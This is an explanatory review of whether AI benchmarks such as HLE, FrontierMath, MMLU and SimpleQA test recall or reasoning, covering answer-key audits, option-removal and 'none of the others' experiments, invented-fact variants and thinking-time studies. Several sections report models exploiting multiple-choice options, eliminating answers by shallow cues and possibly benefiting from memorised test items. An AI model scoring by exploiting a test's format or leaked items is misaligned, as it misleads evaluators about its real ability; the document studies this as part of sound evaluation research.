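The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole set. Outside specialists judged the wording, answer and solution of each question, and several models attempted it eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the question author's solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows results on text-only questions, and its last two columns cover those whose wording or answer changed.

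| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Edited questions, before | Edited questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on the whole set is about 26% of the gain on the edited questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the edits must have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some edits only fixed notation, so not all of these questions had a wrong answer key. The errors lowered every model's score but barely affected the ranking.

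Some of the gain may come from how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They were more likely to examine a question if the models' answers differed from its key, so they could have missed wrong keys that matched the models' answers. Models also suggested some corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but corrections found this way tend to move the key towards the answers models already give. The auditors work for Alibaba and included its Qwen model in their tests, although Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was not unusual.

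One of their corrections shows how a faulty key can change what a question tests. In speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The standard rule gives the chance of accepting a token t as

min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t)).

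With identical models, the two probabilities are equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, because graphics processors can use slightly different arithmetic for drafting and checking. A model that derived 1 from the rule would have lost the mark, because the expected answer required knowing this obscure hardware detail.

Errors also varied by subject. Among mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, 36.8% had an invalid answer, compared with 38.2% in biology and medicine. In engineering, the humanities and physics, most answers were uncertain, meaning the auditors could not say whether they were right. This is partly because some kinds of answer are harder to check. Any competent mathematician can redo a derivation, while a claim about a rare inscription may need one of a handful of specialists. But physics has plenty of derivations too, so a shortage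 of suitable experts may have mattered more. Zhai and colleagues also found that the contributors' solutions were less reliable than their answers, so anyone using those solutions to label the skills in each question would have to correct many of them first.

### What HLE-Diamond changed

HLE's makers have since issued a smaller version, HLE-Diamond. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists it as 1,000 open-answer questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Models therefore can't guess among options, as they could on the roughly one quarter of the original HLE that was multiple choice. The designers chose the even split, so it doesn't show how the original 2,500 questions divide between reasoning and knowledge.

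Because the halves are labelled, recall and reasoning could be reported separately, but Artificial Analysis enters HLE-Diamond in its overall index as one score. In October 2026 it reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model could get that score with 68% on each half, or with 90% on knowledge and 46% on reasoning. Publishing both figures would require no extra testing. They would still separate results by kind of question, not by how the model answered, so a model could answer some of the 500 reasoning questions from memory.

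### Measuring the mix in other benchmarks

Researchers have tried several ways of measuring what skills benchmarks require, and they disagree on what to count. *LLMs Meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) maps the most widely used benchmarks onto the levels of Bloom's taxonomy. It reports significant gaps in the range of skills covered and finds that models generally did better at the lower levels. This kind of map helps identify neglected abilities, but it is less useful for estimating how much of a benchmark is recall, since one benchmark can contain questions at several levels.

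Their finding about lower levels also depends on which recall questions a benchmark uses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that six models did worse on the obscure facts in AA-Omniscience than on questions about cause and effect. Both results can be right if the older benchmarks test common facts that appear often in training data.

The clearest published estimate of the share of recall questions comes from medicine. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa et al., 2025) uses a trained classifier to divide the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks into reasoning and knowledge sets. The classifier assigned only 32.8% to complex reasoning. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning ones, so the classifier separates questions on which this model performs differently.

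The classifier was right 81% of the time, which was comparable to human performance but still leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that it is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and let p be the true share of reasoning questions. The share it reports would then be

0.81p + 0.19(1 − p) = 0.328,

which gives p ≈ 0.22. If it makes more mistakes in one direction than the other, the true share could be higher or lower than this. In any case, the other questions aren't necessarily pure recall. A two-way division has to put a question that needs one easy inference somewhere, and a label of "complex reasoning" would exclude it.

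A set of scales called ADeLe rates a question's demands for knowledge and reasoning separately, so a question can score high on both. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses a language model to rate questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, including separate ones for logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual a question is. The Hebrew question would score high on knowledge and fairly low on quantitative reasoning, and the sphere question would do the opposite.

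These ratings showed that some benchmarks test a mix of abilities not indicated by their names. One set of civil-service exam questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition. Counting the whole set as reasoning would overstate how much of a model's failure comes from poor logic.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim and colleagues (2025) located the parameters that mattered most for each of ten abilities in three models, disabled them, and measured how far scores fell on ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels could depend on quite different combinations. Disabling an ability that a task didn't need sometimes improved the score.

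This is closer to evidence about response processes than any label based on reading the question. As in Fartale and colleagues' experiment, though, an apparent ability may instead reflect the subject matter of the examples. The profile also describes only the models that Kim and colleagues tested, and a model that has memorised more of a benchmark could have a different profile.

The studies disagree most clearly on whether a single question can sensibly be classified as testing either recall or reasoning. Thapa and colleagues' division assumes that it can. The ADeLe ratings and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that most questions need some of each. If so, the 32.8% figure depends heavily on where the classifier separates the two. Applying that figure outside medicine, or adding it to Bloom percentages from another study, would be unwise.

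### Short answers after long derivations

Some benchmarks provide strong evidence that a checkable answer can require a great deal of reasoning. FrontierMath, which Glazer and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest can take days. The answers are also designed to be very hard to guess. A model might still infer the right number from a pattern it hasn't proved, but that would be incomplete reasoning rather than recall.

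The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI commissioned much of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, so its models' scores are not ideal evidence of how they found the answers. A mathematician who has not seen the problems would still need long derivations to solve them.

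High scores on TheoPhysEval are harder to attribute to prior exposure because its 50 calculations were unpublished. Chandra and colleagues (2026) built it from well-defined research problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them. Several of its answers were marked wrong at first, until it turned out that the model had found errors in the human solutions. Derivation questions can therefore have faulty answer keys too, but people can settle disputes by checking the working.

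SimpleQA Verified uses the same kind of short answer for almost the opposite purpose. Haas and colleagues (2025) built it to measure parametric knowledge, the facts a model has stored in training. It contains 1,000 questions from OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA, cleaned up to address wrong labels, repetition and an uneven choice of topics. A typical SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Because the benchmark is meant to test recall, a high share of recall is not a defect.

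OpenAI chose questions for the original SimpleQA that GPT-4 got wrong. HLE's makers did much the same with a larger group of models. Keeping the questions that models fail leads to more obscure facts when the questions ask for facts and harder derivations when they ask for derivations, so this method alone doesn't determine whether a benchmark tests recall or reasoning.

### Format, subject or selection?

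The answer format has little effect on how much a benchmark tests recall or reasoning. SimpleQA Verified and FrontierMath both ask for short answers without offering options, but SimpleQA Verified asks almost entirely for facts, while FrontierMath requires hours of work. The format does limit the kind of reasoning a benchmark can include. It can test whether a model finds a result, but not whether the model can justify the result, plan a study or decide which question is worth asking.

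Subject probably matters more, since medicine has a huge number of facts to test, while in mathematics it is easy to invent problems nobody has solved. It is hard to say how much more, because the medical benchmarks also differ from FrontierMath in their purpose and authors, and many borrow from human exams. Schuwirth and colleagues found that medical questions can call for reasoning by describing a patient, so a low share of reasoning is partly the question writers' choice.

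Question selection probably best explains what is peculiar about HLE. HLE invited trivia, mathematics and unpublished laboratory findings, then kept the questions that the models of 2024 got wrong. This process could produce both the hummingbird question and the sphere question, as well as an unusually large number of wrong answers in the key. If contributors had received different instructions, the same answer format and filter could have produced something close to SimpleQA or FrontierMath.

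No study has yet varied these causes one at a time. A fairly cheap experiment would ask specialists in a single subject to write exact-match questions, half of them under a brief that allows trivia and half under a brief that requires a derivation, and then filter all the questions with the same models. Comparing the two sets before and after filtering would show how much of the recall came from the brief and how much from the filter. Until then, any exact split between the two would be a guess, but "mostly recall" is a poor description of checkable benchmarks in general. It fits SimpleQA Verified and may fit many medical question sets, but it doesn't fit FrontierMath or TheoPhysEval, and HLE is too mixed to be called mostly recall or mostly reasoning.

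## What happens to AI scores when the options, facts or wording are changed?

Sorting a benchmark's questions into recall and reasoning doesn't show how a particular model answered them. Experimenters can get closer to that by writing two versions of each question. Both need the same reasoning, but memory helps with only one. If a model does worse on the version where memory doesn't help, memory may have contributed to its score on the other.

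Carbon-14 question (b) gives the half-life and asks how much of an 80 g sample remains after 17,190 years. Changing 80 g to 96 g makes a fair second version. The sample still halves three times and the answer is still a whole number, 12 g, but a model that has memorised "10 g" will be wrong. Changing 80 g to 83 g is less fair, because the answer, 10.375 g, takes harder arithmetic. Changing the time to 22,920 years adds a fourth halving. A model could lose marks on either of the last two versions without having memorised anything.

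The two versions therefore have to match in the number and difficulty of their steps, their clarity, the reliability of their answer keys, the chance of a lucky guess and how strictly they are marked. It is safest to build both from the same questions. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, showed a gap in scores between real and fictitious material, but according to *MemoReason* its two sets contained different questions, which could explain the whole gap.

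### Taking the options away

One simple change is to remove the options from a multiple-choice question. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the model was given the options before reasoning. In another, it was never given them and had to write its own answer. In a third, it reasoned first and was given the options only when it had to pick one.

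Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options first than when they had none. Some of that is luck. A model that can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions can guess on the rest, which should bring it to about 70%. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as what remains after allowing for such guesses. Their formula is equivalent to

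E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k],

where each A is an accuracy and k is the number of options. If the model in this example scored 90% with options, E would be 0.20, or 20 extra correct answers per 100 questions. Nearly every model they tested scored higher with options than guessing could explain.

A model might also get a slightly wrong result and choose the nearest option. For instance, a model that misremembers a half-life and gets 9.89 g could still choose the correct answer if "10 g" is in the list. A reasoning model chose the nearest option in this way in about 23% of the cases where it was right with options and wrong without them.

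Marking may account for some of the rest. A program compared the free answers with the key, without using a language model to recognise paraphrases. Raman and colleagues left out questions that the program couldn't grade, but it probably still rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The 30 to 40 points therefore probably overstate how much the options helped.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer scores when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This is hard to enforce with reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. Qwen3 was an exception because the experimenters could switch off its reasoning before showing it the options.

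### Elimination, a third way to be right

Suppose question (c), which leaves out the half-life, comes with the options 10 g, 80 g, 95 g and 160 g. A model can rule out the last three using only the fact that radioactive samples shrink, without recalling the half-life or the answer and without doing any halving. Elimination takes a little knowledge and a little inference, but the inference is about the options, not the problem. A benchmark would therefore be wrong to count the correct answer as either recall or a solution.

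Researchers can hide the question to test how well a model picks the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would earn 25% and 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which is meant to be the harder test, and these may differ in style from the right ones. The experiment shows how much information about the answer the options contain, but it doesn't measure how much of that information an ordinary model uses.

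Raman and colleagues tested models without this special training. MMLU-Pro was harder for most of them to exploit than MMLU. But reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from MMLU's, so adding harder wrong options does not reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the question and told them to use "any strategy necessary". GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options. They then classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces from three models. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts about each option, ruled out false statements, or worked out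 what the question must have been and answered that.

When a model answered an ARC item correctly by inferring the hidden question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, against 9% when its answer was wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since reconstructing the question takes skill. That seems fair, but a science benchmark is meant to measure a different skill. A model could also guess the question well because it had seen the test in training. No reasoning trace reproduced a question word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out such leakage.

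Some of these shortcuts are easy to fix. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

Options can also help a model remember. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions in several languages. It answered 46.9% correctly with no options, 75.8% when the prompt listed the right answer with three wrong ones, and 42.2% when it listed only the three wrong ones. The options helped only when the right answer was among them, so they must have done more than show what kind of answer was wanted.

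Wen and colleagues also removed some of the model's parameters, which makes models cheaper to run. The reduced model could no longer produce the date the Azores were discovered, but it picked "Around 1427" from a list. People similarly recognise names they can't recall. Removing the options therefore takes away an aid to recall as well as the chance to eliminate wrong answers, and the drop in score doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

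### Marking free answers

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple choice should not be the standard format for testing models. Choosing from a list tests whether a model can validate an answer, while most users want it to produce one. They estimate that 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for an evaluation or comparison. By contrast, 79% of the tasks on the OpenLLM leaderboard were multiple choice.

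They also argue that multiple choice mostly tests the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy. The school evidence is more mixed, since about half of the higher-order questions on Massachusetts English tests were multiple choice. Their point about production doesn't depend on this claim, because a question can require analysis without requiring the examinee to produce an answer.

One of their proposals is to keep the options but ask the model to justify its choice. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel", but its justification correctly describes them as forms of energy. A grader who saw only the chosen letter might wrongly conclude that the model lacked this fact. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* likewise warns that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to its mistake.

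The other main proposal is to drop the options, which requires a cheap way to mark free answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model compares the response with a reference answer. On hard competition mathematics, answer matching agreed almost perfectly with rule-based grading, while multiple-choice marks had an agreement of only 0.26 out of 1. In 85% of the disagreements, the tested model got the problem right in multiple choice but wrong in free response.

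On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, scores fell by more than 20% under answer matching, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from options. The best model tested scored 60%. Some smaller commercial chat models rose in the rankings, while several open-weight models fell. People's scores on multiple-choice and written-answer questions correlate almost perfectly when the questions share a stem, so the format seems to matter more for ranking models than for ranking pupils.

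These results cover only questions that make sense without their options. Two people checked that each question was specific enough and had a single correct answer. Their check removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Without it, vague questions would have lowered the free-answer scores for reasons unrelated to the models. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or a list of several answers.

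Answer matching stops a model from finding the answer by ruling out wrong options, but not from recalling it. A model that has memorised "10 g" can write it in a blank space as easily as it can pick it from a list.

### Making "none of the other answers" correct

Another design replaces the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer succeed by linking the question to a familiar phrase. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tested this design in *None of the Others*, using 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. The table shows some of the results on the English version of MMLU.

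| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Drop relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |

Across all the models and datasets, the relative drop ranged from 10% to 93%. The two models trained to write reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, generally had the smallest drops, though all the models are now old.

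Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to memorisation, but memorisation alone doesn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9%. A model with no help from memory could still get about 25% by guessing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". The researchers suggest that models learn in training that this option is usually wrong. In this experiment it was always right, so that habit made a correct answer less likely on every altered question.

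The results on the private questions also count against memorisation as the main explanation. Models could hardly have memorised unpublished questions, yet the average relative drop was about 50% on these, compared with 57% on English MMLU. Most of the effect must therefore come from something other than having seen the test. The models may have been recalling facts from other texts, avoiding the new option, or struggling to reject three wrong answers.

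Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) are more cautious about exposure in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a later summary of the work that covers 16 models. Models did slightly better on the private questions in their original form, which suggests that difficulty matters more than exposure. The researchers still interpret the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of partial contamination.

Raman and colleagues used a fairer version of the design. With four options, "none" was correct in only a quarter of the questions, and in the rest it replaced a wrong option. A model that always avoided "none" would therefore lose at most a quarter of the marks. Most models still scored 2 to 15 points lower when the correct answer was missing. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" 58% of the time when that was correct, and was rarely misled into choosing it when another option was correct. The 42% it missed could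 reflect either reluctance to choose "none" or failure to solve the problem.

The replacement can also make a question harder. Many medical questions ask for the best of several treatments. If the best one is removed, the examinee has to judge whether the second-best is acceptable, rather than which treatment is best. This problem doesn't arise with (b), because a model that works out 10 g and sees only 5, 20 and 40 g can confidently choose "none".

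Some altered questions are marked with the wrong answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A clinician checked each one, and only 68 ended up in the test set. Sánchez Salido and colleagues relied on an automatic filter for MMLU. If another option were defensible in a tenth of their altered questions, a model that reasoned perfectly could lose 10 points, nearly as many as DeepSeek-R1-70B lost.

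### How certain is a paired drop?

Bedi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 questions correctly in their original form and 57 in their altered form. The drop is 6/68, or 8.8 percentage points. Its uncertainty depends on how many questions changed in each direction. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n the total. Then

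drop = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

and an approximate 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The totals show that b − c = 6 but not what b and c are. The model missed five of the original questions, so c could be anything from 0 to 5.

| | If c is 0 | If c is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong (b) | 6 | 11 |
| Wrong, then right (c) | 0 | 5 |
| Drop | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |
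| Standard error | 3.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 95% interval | 2.1 to 15.6 | −2.5 to 20.2 |

In the first case, the alteration clearly lowered the score. In the second, the data are compatible with no effect, because the model's answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Bedi and colleagues report a statistically significant drop, which suggests that c was small. But they may have calculated their published interval from 74 questions instead of 68, because its ends, 2.7 and 18.9 points, equal 2/74 and 14/74.

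The evidence for larger drops doesn't depend on this detail. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 correct answers to 29, or 38 points. Even if as many answers changed in both directions as the totals allow, the interval for that drop would run from about 20 to 57 points. The calculation covers only sampling error, so it can't show whether the cause was memory, avoidance of the new option or a harder question.

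### Invented facts

*MemoReason*, which appeared in September 2026, changes the facts but keeps the format. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and asks 12 questions about each. It then creates ten fictitious versions of each article with new names, dates and numbers. The model receives the relevant text for both the real and fictitious articles, so it never needs to recall a fact. The experiment measures whether familiarity with a subject helps when the text contains all the necessary information.

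The twins must stay coherent. If an article reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Other rules preserve the order of events and keep quantities within plausible ranges. An AI agent drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours. Nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction, which suggests that automatic rewriting alone would have produced many faulty items.

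All nine models scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small drop in accuracy but an increase of about 80% in its error rate. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, the drops were 6.5 to 8.1 points and statistically significant for every model. The largest single drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model on one type of question.

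The benchmark's makers then looked for the most obvious kind of memory error, in which a model ignores the fictitious text and gives the original, real-world answer. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions were of this kind. Keeping the famous names and changing only the numbers and dates might have made models more likely to recall the old facts, but the rates were still only about 2% to 3% in the four models tested. From these low rates, the makers concluded that direct recall is not the main effect of memory.

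This is good evidence that models seldom give a remembered answer when the text contradicts it. It is weaker evidence about the real articles, where the remembered facts match the text. There, a remembered fact could help a model notice and correct a slip in its reasoning. With an invented article, the model would have no such help, and its wrong answer need not resemble the real fact. Recall could therefore raise the score on the real articles without showing up in the errors that the makers counted.

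The drop may also come partly from difficulty reading the changed text, perhaps because invented names are harder to keep track of. *MemoReason* includes questions whose answers appear directly in the text. On those whose answers changed, all nine models also did worse, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions but 3.1 on the simpler ones, which was within the margin of error, so reading difficulty probably doesn't explain all of its loss.

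If stored facts caused the advantage, one might expect it to be larger for names that appear more often in the training data. The makers checked this for OLMo-3-7B-Think and found no clear relationship. But all 100 articles are about well-known subjects, and the effect could level off once a name is common enough.

### New numbers and extra details

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem is an older form of the same idea. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 set of altered GSM8K problems. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that GSM-Symbolic also added irrelevant details to problems, which lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did.

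The two changes test different things. When a question includes an extra detail, the model also has to work out what to ignore. If question (b) mentioned that the sample sits in a 5 g dish, a model might subtract 5 g from the answer. That would be a reasoning error, and a model that had never seen the original question could make it.

New numbers still cause some losses in 2026 models. *MemoReason* tests this by changing only the numbers and dates in 400 questions, leaving the correct answers the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 86.5% to 82.1%, while two small OLMo 3 models each lost less than one point, which is within the margin of error. On arithmetic questions where the names, numbers and correct answers all changed, all nine models scored lower, and the drop was significant for six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the most, at 7.2 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 12.4.

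So strong models still do somewhat better with familiar figures, but their scores don't collapse when the figures change. Memory may not explain all of this modest drop. The rules keep each new number fairly close in size to the original, but it can still be harder to work with, as 83 g is compared with 80 g. Testing both versions on people who had seen neither would help separate the effects of memory and harder arithmetic. If they also did worse on the new numbers, at least part of the models' drop would come from harder arithmetic.

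## Do extra thinking time or supplied facts reveal which questions need reasoning?

Rewriting a question can make it harder as well as less familiar. Some researchers avoid this by keeping the question the same and varying whether the model can think before answering, whether the prompt includes the necessary facts, and whether the model can use search tools.

The kind of help a model needs to answer a question doesn't always show why it failed without that help. Carbon-14 question (c), for example, leaves out the half-life. If a model gets it right only after writing out a reasoning trace, the question may still not require reasoning. If it succeeds only when the prompt supplies the half-life, missing knowledge may not have been the problem. If it succeeds only with a search engine, it may not have looked up something it couldn't recall.

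### Where thinking helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Sprague, Yin and colleagues, did much to establish the view that thinking mainly helps with reasoning questions. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning trace a model writes when told to think step by step. The researchers searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without CoT, with 1,218 comparisons in all. On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

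The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For question (b), the plan is to divide the time by the half-life and halve the mass that many times, and the rest is arithmetic. On many datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave the models only a small part of the benefit. They did better when they worked through the plan step by step, and usually better still when a Python interpreter or logic solver carried it out. A trace apparently helped those models mainly to keep track of a calculation.

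A question can require more than recall even if thinking doesn't improve models' answers to it. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from thinking on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

Questions that depend on perception are another exception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped far less with it than with text and symbolic tasks. A model has to get the number of mugs from the picture, so the small gain from thinking doesn't mean the question tests recall.

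### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Extra thinking time might help with factual questions, since people sometimes remember a name only after some effort. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in language models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. The title refers to two reasons for a wrong answer: the model never stored the fact, or it stored the fact but can't retrieve it.

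The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A "direct" question follows the order of the Wikipedia page and asks where Oasis first played. A "reverse" question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The ten questions do three jobs:

- Two test storage. The model gets the page's text up to the point just before the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Thinking is off.
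- Four test recall without the page. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a different wording, and the model answers them with thinking off and with thinking on.
- Four are multiple-choice versions, which test whether the model recognises the answer.

Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade, g, is the number of correct responses divided by the number that were clearly correct or incorrect. A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. A stored fact that the model knows with thinking off is "directly recalled". Other stored facts become known only with thinking, and some remain unknown even then.

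The table shows results for four of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, as percentages of all the facts. The last column, calculated from the others, covers only the facts that a model stored but did not recall directly, and gives the share that it recovered by thinking.

| Model | Stored and directly recalled | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, not recalled even with thinking | Recovered by thinking |
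|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% and 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 34% and 26%. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall facts they had stored. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%, but many of the newly stored facts were still hard to recall.

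Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one test to count as stored but four to count as known. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when judged by the direct questions alone and 74% by the reverse questions alone, but about 65% by all four. The storage test may also count some guesses as stored facts, because a page's earlier text may contain clues, although the benchmark was designed to exclude guessable answers.

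GPT-5 was worse at accessing obscure facts than popular ones. It had stored 90.7% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 98.4% of those from the most-visited fifth, a fairly small difference. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 52.9% of the obscure ones and 77.8% of the popular ones. Thinking raised these figures by 26.4 points for obscure facts and 16.0 points for popular ones.

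The direction of a question mattered too. GPT-5 was 9 points worse on reverse questions when it had to produce the answer, but almost 5 points better on them in multiple choice. It had evidently stored the link between the club and the band but often couldn't use it to recall the name. Thinking reduced the 9-point difference to 2.

These results cover facts that appear in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. The answer to HLE's hummingbird question might not be stored at all.

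### Why a gain from thinking doesn't prove that a question needs reasoning

The Boardwalk question would be classed as Remember in Bloom's taxonomy and level 1 in Webb's. Yet thinking raised GPT-5's share of known WikiProfile facts by about 22 percentage points, more than the average gain Sprague and colleagues found in mathematics. The two figures come from different models and scoring rules, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show that thinking can greatly improve results even on questions that ask only for a fact.

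The earlier studies may have missed this because their models had little or no special training in thinking. In WikiProfile, step-by-step prompting recovered another 8.6% of the facts for Gemma 3 27B and 10.3% for GPT-4.1, compared with 21.5% for GPT-5, which was trained to think before answering. Thinking probably also recovered more facts in WikiProfile than it would in an ordinary quiz, because WikiProfile includes reverse questions.

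The models might instead be working out the facts during the extra time. If so, thinking should also help with facts they haven't stored. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), a later summary by two of the researchers, Calderon and Yona, reports that thinking recovers 40–65% of the stored facts that models trained to think can't recall directly, but only 5–15% of unstored ones. The difference supports the recall explanation, though Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference could partly explain it. A model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

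Recall and inference may also be hard to separate within a single trace. A model asked about the Boardwalk might recall that the club was in Manchester, list famous Manchester bands, and recognise Oasis as the right one. This small search through stored facts ends in recall, but a labeller could reasonably call some of the steps reasoning.

The problem is worse for questions that need both a fact and a calculation. Imagine that a model answering (c) recalls the half-life 65% of the time without thinking and 87% with it, roughly GPT-5's rates for stored facts. Let its chance of doing the calculation correctly rise from 90% to 99%, which are invented figures. If the two are independent, its accuracy on (c) rises from

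0.65 × 0.90 ≈ 59% to 0.87 × 0.99 ≈ 86%.

Better recall alone would have raised it to 78%, and better calculation alone to 64%. Most of the total gain of about 28 points came from remembering one number, but someone who saw only the total might credit it to reasoning.

### A benchmark selected by its gain from thinking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, selected reasoning questions by whether extra thinking helped models answer them. They combined ten existing science benchmarks into a suite of 15,567 questions called SciReas, and ran o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, on it at low and high reasoning effort. A smaller set, SciReas-Pro, contains the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort.

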